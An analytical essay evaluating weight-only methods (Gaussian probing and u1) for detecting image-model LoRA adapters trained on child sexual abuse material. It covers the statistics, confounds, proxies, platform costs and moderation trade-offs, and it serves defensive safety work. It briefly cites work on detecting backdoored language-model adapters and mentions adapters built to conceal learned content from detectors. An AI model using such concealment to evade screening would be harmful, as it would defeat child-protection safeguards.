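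| Birds used for training | Birds used for testing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | Both sources | 0.957 |
| Woodpeckers | Many species | 0.85 |
| Many species | Woodpeckers | 0.77 |

Africa and colleagues conclude from this that u1 encodes the subject and not just the source. That is fair, since 0.77 and 0.85 are well above 0.5. But the drop from 0.957 is large, and it means the detector had relied partly on something specific to each source. At an AUROC of 0.77, a random bird adapter scores below a random non-bird adapter almost a quarter of the time. Some of the drop may have occurred because woodpeckers are not typical birds and a detector trained only on them has seen very little variety.

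The lower figures are more relevant to a hosting platform, because people who upload adapters choose their own pictures. These will rarely come from the collection that a safety team used for training.

### Unrelated adapters

Most uploads to a platform have nothing to do with children, so a detector that assigned every landscape to an age group would be useless, even if it worked well on faces. Africa and colleagues took the detector they had trained on child, youth and adult faces and applied it to 627 adapters for birds, scenes, objects and other unrelated subjects.

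The detector divides its probability among three groups, so complete uncertainty would mean one third for each. Its highest probability averaged 0.367, barely above one third, and never exceeded 0.7, the researchers' threshold for a confident answer. An age detector for SDXL also made no confident errors on 627 adapters, with an average of 0.40. If a platform flagged only confident answers, neither detector would have raised a false alarm in these tests.

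The researchers then tried 100 adapters trained on people but without age labels. The detector again gave no confident answers, and its highest probability averaged 0.40. Africa and colleagues see this as a further success because it shows that the detector doesn't respond to just any face. But it could also be a bad sign, because every face has an apparent age, and a detector that had learned to recognise age should have been fairly sure about many of these people. It may have learned something that works mainly on the collection of faces it was trained on. Adding age labels to those 100 adapters would be a simple way to test this.

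### Mixed training images

Real adapters may be trained on pictures of both children and adults. Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on such mixtures, with children in 10% to 90% of the pictures, and scored them with the detector trained only on unmixed examples. Adapters trained on a larger share of pictures of children tended to get higher child scores. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that ranking the adapters by share and by score gave the same order.

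This shows that the detector can rank adapters it was not designed for, and that it measures something that varies by degree. But all the mixtures were harmless and varied only the feature the detector had learned, so the result doesn't show how the detector would respond if the pictures also had sexual content.

### Can a platform simply look for unusual adapters?

Ideally, a platform could learn what ordinary adapters look like and flag any that differ, without needing labelled examples. Africa and colleagues tested this by leaving one category out of the training data and checking whether its adapters stood out. They measured how much each adapter differed by its PCA reconstruction error and its distance from its nearest neighbours.

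Adapters for textures and scenes stood out, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.92, but the AUROC for face adapters was 0.49, no better than guessing. Unusual adapters are often for unusual but harmless subjects, and harmful adapters may not be unusual at all. A platform therefore has to train the classifier on labelled examples.

Africa and colleagues propose training on lawful proxies such as age instead of on abuse. Other work on screening adapters from their weights has used real examples of the problem. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) report 97% accuracy in finding language-model adapters with hidden malicious behaviour, but they could lawfully make such adapters to use as examples.

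### Altered and concealed adapters

Africa and colleagues could still detect the age signal after the routine changes they tried on an adapter's weights, such as storing them less precisely. They also found techniques that were moderately effective against the detector, but withheld the details.

In a separate experiment, the researchers made 60 adapters that, in ordinary use, concealed what they had learned about age, and 60 similar adapters that did not. u1 identified the age group perfectly for the adapters without concealment. For those with concealment, its AUROC was 0.83 overall, 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths.

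The paper wrongly compares these figures with a "chance floor" of 0.33. That is the accuracy expected from guessing among three equally common groups, but these figures are AUROCs, for which guessing gives 0.5 regardless of the number of groups. The result for youths is therefore 0.18 above chance, about half the margin the paper implies.

The results for children and for all three age groups together are still well above guessing, which suggests that concealing a subject from ordinary users doesn't remove it from the weights. But the test included only 60 concealed adapters across the three groups, so the figures for each group are rough, and the researchers tested a kind of concealment they designed themselves.

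## How far can the results so far be trusted?

Most of the evidence for image-free screening comes from two studies with nearly opposite weaknesses. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested Gaussian probing on 126 adapters that specialise in CSAM, but they couldn't control how other people had trained those adapters and could publish very little about them. Africa and colleagues controlled almost everything and trained about 4,730 adapters across all their experiments, but every adapter was harmless, so their results apply to CSAM only if harmless subjects are a good proxy for it.

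One team made all of the adapters behind the larger number, which makes that number less impressive. The team used only ranks of 8, 16 and 32, for example, while about a third of the adapters of known rank in its own survey of a public platform had other ranks. It reports no detection results for adapters that other people made.

### What a perfect score on a small sample shows

Gaussian probing detected all 18 CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. A detector can get a perfect score on a small sample partly by luck. If the adapters are independent, a detector with true recall R catches all n of them with probability Rⁿ, so one with 85% recall would still catch all 18 about 5% of the time.

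We can turn this around to find the lowest recall that is reasonably compatible with a perfect score. Setting Rⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% lower bound:

R = 0.05^(1/n)

The lower bound on the detection rate is about 85% for 18 adapters, 92% for 34 and 96% for 74. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 result therefore can't rule out a detector that misses about one CSAM adapter in seven, while the FLUX result is much stronger. Pooling all 126 adapters would raise the bound to almost 98%, but that figure wouldn't describe any one detector, because each base model has its own classifier.

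The adapters may also not be independent. One person can make many of them, and people who train adapters often save several versions from the same run. A detector that catches one of these near-copies will almost certainly catch the others, so the extra copies add little evidence. A standard approximation from survey statistics replaces n with an effective number of cases:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

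Here m is the number of adapters per maker, and ρ measures how closely the detector's results agree for adapters by the same maker, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If each maker contributed three adapters (an invented figure), the lower bounds would be:

| Base model | CSAM adapters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 85% | 72% | 61% |
| SDXL | 34 | 92% | 84% | 77% |
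| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 96% | 92% | 89% |

Near-copies can also make the test too easy. In each round, Suriyakumar and colleagues used 70% of the adapters for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. If a test adapter has one near-copy, a random split puts that copy in the training set more than 70% of the time. The classifier could then score well because it was trained on a nearly identical file, and do worse on adapters from a new maker. Researchers usually avoid this by keeping all of a maker's adapters in the same set. The paper reports neither this precaution nor a search for near-copies among the CSAM adapters.

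The split also means that each Stable Diffusion 1.5 classifier learned to recognise CSAM adapters from only about 13 examples. It is encouraging that so few were enough, but the reason might be that the harmful and harmless adapters differed in some simple way unrelated to their subjects.

### Did the classifier learn where the adapters came from?

The CSAM adapters came from authorised organisations and the harmless ones from Civitai. If makers in the two groups had different habits, a classifier could separate the groups by those habits without detecting anything about the pictures.

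Such differences exist even within Civitai. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' sample of SDXL adapters, those for adult content had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for ordinary ones, and twice the median learning rate. Makers also use different training software, change different layers and start from different modified versions of a base model. The researchers acknowledge that the CSAM study did not control for these differences.

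The researchers' three tests for shortcuts used only adapters for ordinary and adult content. They had trained all the adapters in two of the tests themselves, so those two can reveal a reliance on certain images but not on certain makers. They report no equivalent tests with the CSAM adapters.

One reason to doubt that the source explains everything is that the raw-weight classifier examined the same files and was much worse at recognising CSAM adapters. An obvious difference between the sources would probably have helped that classifier too, although it had so many numbers to examine and so few examples that it could have missed a fairly obvious difference.

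The other reason is the pattern of false alarms. A classifier that recognised only the source should flag ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai about equally often. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the actual classifier flagged adult adapters more often, as we would expect if it responded to content. On FLUX, the largest of the three samples, it flagged ordinary adapters more often, so this argument doesn't hold there.

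The way the researchers found the adapters may also have made the task easier. Authorities are more likely to know about CSAM adapters that people label openly or trade widely, and these may not resemble the ones that remain hidden. For the harmless groups, the researchers took adapters from a version of Civitai restricted to ordinary content and checked their descriptions and sample images. They found the adult adapters by searching for sexual keywords. These methods are a sensible way to get clean labels, but they probably leave out many of the borderline files that a platform would find hardest to judge.

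Harmless adapters from the same source as the harmful ones would be a better comparison. For example, police who seize a computer with a CSAM adapter on it may also find adapters for landscapes or cartoon characters. A detector that flags those too is probably responding to the source. Researchers could also train a detector on CSAM adapters from one organisation and test it on those from another. When Africa and colleagues ran the equivalent test with two collections of bird pictures, u1 became clearly less accurate.

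### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Suriyakumar and colleagues have to keep the CSAM adapters' names and locations secret, because a reader could use them to find the files. They also ask anyone who discovers a weakness in the method to report it privately and publish it only after the organisations using the method have fixed it.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the labels or finding out whether the 74 FLUX adapters came from many makers or only a few. Another team can repeat the experiment only with the help of an authorised organisation.

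Some of the missing information would not help anyone find a harmful file, so the researchers could probably publish it. This includes the number of makers and supplying organisations, the number of near-copies, and the results with each maker's adapters kept together. Counting makers might be impossible if the files are anonymous, but a program could still group very similar files. OpenAI has documented its CSAM image classifier more fully, despite working with equally sensitive material. Its model card has sections on dataset composition, duplicate removal, performance across demographic groups and testing by outside partners.

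Africa and colleagues' main results are easier to check. They used public image collections, so another laboratory can train similar adapters without special permission.

### Can apparent age stand in for abuse?

Africa and colleagues call age the "closest legally and ethically testable proxy" for the child-related part of CSAM, and they have a good case. An adapter trained on CSAM has normally learned something about how children look. A safety team can lawfully train a detector for that, with adult faces as the difficult comparison, without waiting for police to find harmful examples. In the experiments, the detector gave higher child scores to adapters trained on a larger share of children's pictures, and it gave no confident answers about unrelated subjects.

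A good age detector should give a high child score to an adapter trained on a grandchild's portraits as well as to one trained on abuse images. The study doesn't show that u1 can tell the two apart, because the researchers never tested the combination of children and sexual content. They acknowledge that their results don't guarantee that the method will work on CSAM.

A platform might try to solve this with two detectors, one for children and one for adult sexual content, and flag adapters that score high on both. Whether this works depends on how an adapter represents the combination. Suppose a layer's output has only two numbers, and that adapters trained on images of children have a u1 of (1, 0) while those trained on adult sexual content have (0, 1). An adapter that learned both might have a u1 of about (0.7, 0.7), and both detectors would respond, though less strongly. But real layers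 have hundreds of output numbers, so the combination could have a direction at right angles to both, in which case neither detector would respond.

One experiment suggests that a detector can pick up a minority subject in a mixed training set, at least when that subject differs clearly from the rest. Africa and colleagues added pictures of faces to the training images of otherwise unrelated adapters. Even when faces made up only 5–10% of the pictures, u1 distinguished these adapters from ones without faces with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88.

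The age detector was also trained only on synthetic faces. Creţu and colleagues had a similar problem when they used children wearing glasses as their proxy. They point out that CSAM may not show a face and that their tests didn't cover body poses.

Only Suriyakumar's team has tested the same methods on both a lawful subject and CSAM, and for one method, results on the lawful subject were a poor guide to results on CSAM. On Civitai adapters for SDXL, using raw weights worked about as well as Gaussian probing for recognising adult content, but much worse for recognising CSAM adapters. The small number of CSAM adapters may explain much of that drop, but tests on adult content alone would have given little reason to expect it.

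Researchers could strengthen the case for proxies without any illegal material by testing a lawful combination. They could train separate detectors for children and for glasses, then apply both to four groups of adapters:

- adapters trained on children without glasses
- adapters trained on adults with glasses
- adapters trained on both of these kinds of picture
- adapters trained on children wearing glasses

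If the detectors could separate the last group from the third, the two-detector approach would look much more promising. Repeating the experiment with several other pairs of subjects would show whether the result was specific to glasses.

An authorised organisation could check this more directly by running the existing age detectors on the CSAM adapters it already holds. This would take very little computing, because u1 comes from the file alone. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL detectors should work as they are. The FLUX detector would need some care, because it was trained on adapters for FLUX.1-schnell and the CSAM adapters are for FLUX.1-dev.

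### What the evidence leaves out

The experiments support the claim that the method recognised the available adapters trained on CSAM. They don't show what other models can produce, so they don't support Suriyakumar's broader claim to Zewe that platforms and police can now "actually test whether a model is capable of generating CSAM". The two studies together also leave several common kinds of file untested.

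| | Gaussian probing | u1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base models tested | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX.1-schnell |
| Full fine-tunes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Merged or stacked adapters | Not tested | Not tested |
| Video models | Not tested | Not tested |
| Changes only to the text encoder | Tested with adult content | Not tested |

A full fine-tune can change every weight in a model. An auditor who knows the original model could subtract its weights and study the difference, much as Zhong and Raghunathan did with language models. But the difference might not be low-rank, and the auditor may not know which original to subtract. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave complete models to future work. They expect model size and the shortage of labelled examples to be greater problems there than with adapters.

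Africa and colleagues analyse merged adapters mathematically, but caution that their theorems are about directions in the weights and don't prove what a combined model can generate.

The results so far include no tests on video models, which is a serious gap given the sharp rise in AI-generated abuse videos. About 1,000 of the adapters in Africa and colleagues' platform survey, or 1.7%, were for Wan, a family of video models.

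In the same survey, about 91% of adapters belonged to the three families of base models that the studies covered. But a family can include many versions, and a detector for one version may not work on another. When Gaussian probing learns from real CSAM adapters, nobody can train the classifier for a new base model until offenders have made such adapters for it and authorities have found them. Proxy detectors don't have this delay, which is a strong practical reason for making them work.

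Among the 13,224 adapters with detailed training records, 49.5% involved some training of the text encoder. Most of these probably changed the denoising network too, so u1 would still have data to use. Gaussian probing can include the text encoder, which helped in the adult-content study. But the layers that Suriyakumar and colleagues describe for the CSAM study are all in the denoising network, so it is unclear how well the method would detect a CSAM adapter that changed only the text encoder.

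### Work since July 2026

By early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of the CSAM results. The closest to a replication is Africa and colleagues' version of Gaussian probing, which worked well on harmless adapters. It shows that another team can rebuild the method, although that team thanks two of the method's inventors, Suriyakumar and Wilson, for discussions. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for a prompt that reveals an adapter's subject, but the last step renders images, so the method is unsuitable for CSAM.

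The MIT team plans to test Gaussian probing on more adapters, according to Zewe. A larger sample would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but it wouldn't resolve the question about sources if the new adapters came from the same places.

### A decisive test

The best test would be for an authorised body to run finished detectors on adapters that the detectors' developers had never seen. In the United States, that body would probably have to be a police agency, given the limits on hotlines that Kale and colleagues describe. The developers could supply a program for the police to run on their own computers.

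The developers would first have to freeze the whole program, including the layers, the classifier and the threshold for flagging a file. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't make clear whether they used adapters outside the final test to choose the layers and the way of combining them. Any overlap probably didn't affect the results much, but freezing the program would remove the doubt. Testing the frozen program would also measure one finished classifier, whereas cross-validation averages the results of five.

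The test set should include:

- CSAM adapters from sources that supplied none of the training examples, with no more than one per maker
- harmless adapters found on the same computers or sites as the CSAM adapters
- adapters trained on lawful pictures of children
- adapters for adult content, including some that depict young-looking adults
- ordinary adapters from a public platform

The body should run all of them on the same hardware and report each group separately. It should also try a simple classifier that uses only basic facts such as an adapter's rank and which layers it changes. If that classifier did nearly as well as the real detectors, the test set would still contain a shortcut.

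A detector would have to catch 59 out of 59 independent CSAM adapters for a given base model, or at least 92 out of 93, to show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 95%. Showing recall of at least 99% with the same confidence would require catching 299 out of 299. Adapters from that many independent makers may be hard to find, so 59 is a more realistic first goal.

The body could run Gaussian probing, u1 and a combination of the two on the same files. It could then publish the numbers of makers, detections and false alarms in each group without identifying any adapter.

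The MIT and Thorn researchers could do part of this now, without obtaining more CSAM adapters, by training a few hundred adapters on lawful pictures of children and counting how many their existing classifier flags as CSAM.

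## What could a hosting platform do with these methods?

A hosting platform could run Gaussian probing or u1 on every adapter at upload, before anyone else can download it. The benefit would depend mostly on how many harmless files the platform flagged and what its staff could lawfully do next.

### Uploads and current practice

A platform may have far fewer files to screen than the usual figure for Civitai suggests. That figure, hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a month, comes from a case study by RunPod, a company that rents out computing power. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite it to show how much there is to screen, but it counts adapters that users trained, and many of those are probably never published. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) analysed 230,000 models from Civitai, roughly what a single month would add if users shared everything they trained.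 Zewe writes only of thousands of variants published online every month.

*Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) gives Civitai's own account of its practice up to January 2025, which Thorn did not verify. Civitai bans models meant for generating CSAM or photorealistic depictions of minors. Software checks each model's title, description and sample images for signs of minors, and users can report a model. When staff confirm a model is harmful, they remove it and add its hash to a block list, and a daily job searches the rest of the site for copies. Civitai reported removing 183 models optimised for CSAM this way since April 2024.

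These checks examine the page around an adapter, or recognise a file that someone has already reported. Civitai did not assess new models before releasing them, and said a lack of automated tools had kept it from checking its whole catalogue. It planned to try running models on fixed prompts and scanning the results, but the law restricts such testing for CSAM. In 2026 Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote that Civitai still depended on reports from users and outsiders to find harmful models.

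According to Portnoff, Civitai's report form asks for evidence that the reported model generated the offending content. For CSAM, a user could hardly provide that evidence without making or finding an illegal image.

Civitai also filters prompts on its online generator, where it had caught 252,511 that broke its rules. It modifies some of the models there so that they cannot produce CSAM. Neither measure affects someone who downloads an adapter and runs it on their own computer.

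Hugging Face generally prohibits models that can produce CSAM, but Kale and colleagues report that enforcement of such policies varies. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) audited Hugging Face Spaces, small apps that run a model in the browser, and found evidence of safeguards in only 3% of them. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual and 6.7% targeted a minor. The audit covered apps, not adapter uploads, but its findings don't suggest that Hugging Face examines files closely.

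### How many flags would be right

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 adapters, 50 of them harmful, and its detector catches all 50. Suppose also that a member of staff spends ten minutes on each flag. (These numbers are invented.) The false positive rate then decides how useful the flags are:

| False positive rate | Harmless adapters flagged | Flags that are right | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
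| 4.21% | About 4,200 | 1 in 85 | 710 hours |
| 1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 21 | 175 hours |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 1 in 3 | 25 hours |

The top row uses the rate that Suriyakumar and colleagues measured for ordinary FLUX adapters. The rate for ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL adapters was under 1%, so the middle row is closer for those models.

Nobody knows what share of uploads is harmful. Civitai's 183 removals average about 20 a month, but they include only models that people noticed. If five of the 100,000 were harmful, a 1% false positive rate would mean that only one flag in 201 was correct.

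Even one harmful file in every 21 examined is a large improvement on choosing files at random, which would find one in 2,000. A rate of one in 21 is good enough for deciding which files staff should examine first, but far too low to justify accusing anyone.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make screening much easier, but the published tests are too small to show that a detector has achieved it. Even if a detector flagged none of 1,000 harmless adapters, its true rate could be 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless adapters with no false alarms.

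A platform could run that test itself, because it has a huge number of adapters, nearly all of them harmless. It could also choose a stricter threshold. Suriyakumar and colleagues assigned each adapter to the class with the highest probability, so their error rates apply to one setting of the detector. A stricter setting would flag fewer harmless files but might miss some harmful ones, and only an organisation that lawfully holds CSAM adapters could measure how many.

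### What screening would cost

Gaussian probing with 512 noise samples and 30 steps takes 15,360 passes through the denoising network for each adapter. Assuming a graphics processor (GPU) runs Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 50 passes a second, one adapter takes about five minutes. Screening 100,000 adapters would take 12 GPUs about a month. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per GPU, the screening would cost about $17,000, or 17 cents per adapter. That seems affordable for a large platform, though perhaps not for a volunteer-run site.

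The compute needed to screen FLUX adapters is harder to estimate. Each pass takes much more work because the network is larger, but the CSAM study used only four noise samples, or 120 passes per adapter. If four samples are enough, screening a FLUX adapter takes little compute. If a platform needs hundreds to reduce the 4.21% false positive rate, FLUX adapters could take more compute than any other part of the job, since the FLUX family made up more than two thirds of the adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues.

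The u1 method needs very little computation by comparison. For a rank-16 adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, finding the directions takes tens of millions of arithmetic operations, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a second. Even at one second per file, one machine would process 100,000 adapters in about 28 hours.

A platform could also keep the u1 summaries and use them to score its whole catalogue again whenever the classifier improved, without reopening the adapter files. A summary for SDXL has 83,200 numbers, so summaries of 230,000 adapters would take up about 77 gigabytes and fit on a laptop. Keeping the averaged activations from Gaussian probing would have the same benefit and save far more computing.

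#### A cheap screen before an expensive one

Because u1 takes less computing than Gaussian probing, a platform could run u1 on every adapter and probe only the ones it flags. Suppose u1 catches 49 of the 50 harmful adapters and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. About 5,000 adapters then need probing instead of 100,000, which cuts the computing for probing by about 95%. If probing catches all 49 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless adapters it receives, about 50 false alarms remain, and about half of the final flags are right.

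That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. Africa and colleagues found that combining the methods improved accuracy on harmless subjects, but they combined the scores for every adapter instead of using one method as a first screen, and they describe the result as an analysis, not a deployed pipeline. For CSAM, the only u1 detectors available recognise apparent age. Used as a first screen, one would send many adapters trained on lawful pictures of children on to probing, and nobody has published how often probing mistakes those for CSAM adapters. If probing flagged a fifth of the harmless adapters it received, the platform would again have about 1,000 false alarms.

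A two-step screen also misses every harmful adapter that its first step misses. The platform would have to send some files straight to probing, such as those that change only the text encoder, because they contain none of the weights that u1 is based on.

Screening with u1 first also involves a legal trade-off. It reads weights without creating a latent, so the platform would do far fewer of the runs whose legal status in the United States is unclear. But it would then be running mainly adapters it already had some reason to suspect, which weakens its defence that it doesn't knowingly run harmful files. A platform should get legal advice on this design before adopting it to save money.

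### What to do with a flagged adapter

Suppose a detector flags an adapter called "Test 4" that has no description. For most other subjects, a moderator would load the adapter and generate a few images to check it. The law forbids that here, and Meta reports the same limit on testing its own models in Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025).

The platform can start by holding the upload so that nobody can download it. This is quick and reversible, and it prevents copies from spreading while staff investigate. But without a deadline, a hold could become a ban that nobody has to justify. At a 1% false positive rate, about 1,000 makers of harmless adapters would be waiting for an answer.

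Staff can then check the metadata, run an image classifier on any sample pictures, and compare the file with hash lists. A match with a known harmful file is, for practical purposes, enough to conclude that the adapter is harmful. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that it is safe, and the likely mistake is to release a harmful adapter because its page looks innocent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* shows how little a page may reveal. After Civitai banned models of real people, users uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face under generic names that didn't reveal their purpose.

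Asking uploaders about their training data may help with honest mistakes. Civitai has considered making developers confirm that they cleaned their training data, and Portnoff suggests that a platform could refuse a model if the answers lacked detail. But an offender can invent a good answer, and a hobbyist who kept no records may give a poor one. An offender who is asked also learns that someone is suspicious. Staff should ask for a description of the training pictures, not the pictures themselves, since an offender might otherwise send CSAM.

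The platform could partly check the answer without generating anything. If the uploader says that "Test 4" draws a cartoon dragon, the platform could use PAIA to test the claim against lawful pictures of that dragon. A negative result would suggest that the uploader is lying or that the training failed. A positive result would confirm that the adapter draws the dragon but would not rule out a second subject.

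A platform could refer a flagged file to the police, who can lawfully test it. But police resources are limited, and sending them every flagged file would make the real cases hard to find, as happened at NCMEC with Amazon's million reports. A false referral can also seriously harm an innocent person. American platforms must report CSAM that they become aware of, but a classifier's score for a file of weights probably does not trigger that duty.

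It would be better to send uncertain cases to an authorised civilian tester, but Britain's scheme for appointing testers is not yet working. Even a tester can wrongly clear an adapter, because failing to generate abuse imagery with it doesn't prove that it can't produce any.

The platform can decline to host a file without proving a crime, so it doesn't have to resolve every case. It seems reasonable to refuse an adapter if its score is strong and the explanation is unconvincing, to allow an appeal, and to involve the police only when other evidence supports the score. Wrongly refusing an adapter deprives its maker of an audience on one site, which is a real harm but a much smaller one than a false accusation of child abuse.

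A platform's rules affect what counts as an error. An adapter that produces photorealistic pictures of a grandchild already breaks Civitai's rules, so Civitai might want a detector to find it. Staff would still need to treat its maker as having broken a hosting rule, not as a suspected offender.

Civitai also restricts some models to its own servers, where it can filter prompts and scan the generated pictures. This restriction might suit an adapter that raises only mild concerns. It would be a bad choice for one suspected of specialising in CSAM, because the platform itself might generate the material. Civitai put the accuracy of its output detectors at only 75% to 80%.

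### Could screening become censorship?

A system that recognises one kind of adapter can usually learn to recognise others. Critics can fairly worry that a platform would first screen for CSAM, which almost nobody defends, and later use the same system against lawful adult or artistic work.

Payment companies can influence what a platform forbids, and cheap automated screening would make new bans easier to enforce. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content in 2025 after payment companies objected to them. In May of that year, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai also banned models of real people, citing payment processors and new legislation. There are good reasons for the second ban, since people used such models to make sexual images of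 others without their consent.

The u1 method would be especially easy to repurpose, because a platform can lawfully train adapters on most subjects, and Africa and colleagues got good results on their own categories with only a few dozen examples of each.

False alarms would also affect makers of lawful adult content more than others. Suppose 40,000 of the 100,000 uploads are for adult content, and the false positive rate is 3% for those and 0.5% for the rest, in line with the results for SDXL. Adult adapters would then account for 1,200 of the 1,500 false alarms, or 80%, and their makers would have some reason to feel singled out.

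Suriyakumar and colleagues write that deciding which capabilities are unacceptable is partly a moral question, and that without clear policies and human oversight, filtering "could easily drift towards forms of censorship". They also suggest a milder use for their method, correcting the labels of adult adapters that uploaders have marked as ordinary.

A platform would answer much of the objection by publishing the list of categories it screens for, using a separate classifier for each and reporting how often it flags lawful adapters. Human oversight is a weaker answer for CSAM. A moderator can check an adult label by generating a picture, but for a CSAM flag has little to go on beyond the score, the adapter's page and what the uploader says. Moderators therefore need the power to overrule the detector when no other evidence supports the flag, or they will only be approving its decisions.

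These concerns are a reason to keep the screening's purpose narrow and to make any extension to another category a separate, public decision. They are not a good reason to let adapters trained on CSAM circulate.

### Reporting weaknesses in private

Suriyakumar and colleagues ask anyone who privately reports a weakness in Gaussian probing to explain how they found it, include a working demonstration and share any plans to publish. The team promises to help fix the weakness, and the fix should reach every current user before the researcher publishes.

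Private reporting is common in computer security, and the case for it is stronger here. If offenders learned of a weakness first, they could get harmful adapters past the screen, and fixing the screen later would not retrieve copies already downloaded. Fixes may also be slow, because retraining the classifier could require CSAM adapters that only a few authorised organisations hold, and each platform would then have to scan its catalogue again.

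The policy is missing a deadline. Security researchers often give a company a fixed period to act, commonly 90 days, and then publish even if it hasn't. Without a deadline, a weakness that nobody can repair might stay secret indefinitely, and a platform could keep trusting a detector that no longer works. Publishing the full attack method would be irresponsible, but the team could announce that a serious weakness exists and how much it reduces recall.

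### Deployment and reach

As of early December 2026, no platform appears to have announced that it uses either method. Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote only that some organisations "may" start to deploy Gaussian probing in partnership with Thorn, and Zewe's July 2026 article describes what a platform could do. Africa and colleagues hope that safety teams and police will evaluate u1. They also mention "flagged in-the-wild LoRAs", but withhold their locations and don't explain how they were flagged.

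Thorn would be a natural distributor because it already supplies a hash list of models that people have verified as optimised for CSAM. Invoke, which makes software for generating images, blocks every model on that list. If one platform's detector flagged an unknown adapter and an authorised body confirmed that it was harmful, Thorn could add the adapter's hash to the list, and every participating company could block exact copies without running a detector.

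Sharing would matter because files banned from one site often move to another. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its policy, and the researchers who studied the site had a hash for each. 404 Media still found thousands on Hugging Face. A platform that screens carefully may protect its own users while offenders move to one that doesn't.

Many harmful adapters never reach a public platform because people exchange them privately. Africa and colleagues point out that u1 could help find these too, since it needs no description or metadata. Police could run it on a seized computer, where harmful files are likely to be much more common than on a public site. If 100 of 1,000 adapters on seized computers were harmful, a detector that caught them all with a 1% false positive rate would raise nine false alarms, and 92% of its flags would be correct. Police could also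 lawfully investigate each flag, which a platform cannot, so they may be able to use these methods well before platforms can.

The software that people use to run adapters can also check them. Invoke applies Thorn's hash list in both its free, open-source program and its paid service, so the check can cover adapters that never passed through a hosting platform. The company acknowledges that it can't fully control how people use the free version, from which it receives no data. Such a check could stop a casual user, but a determined offender can use other software.
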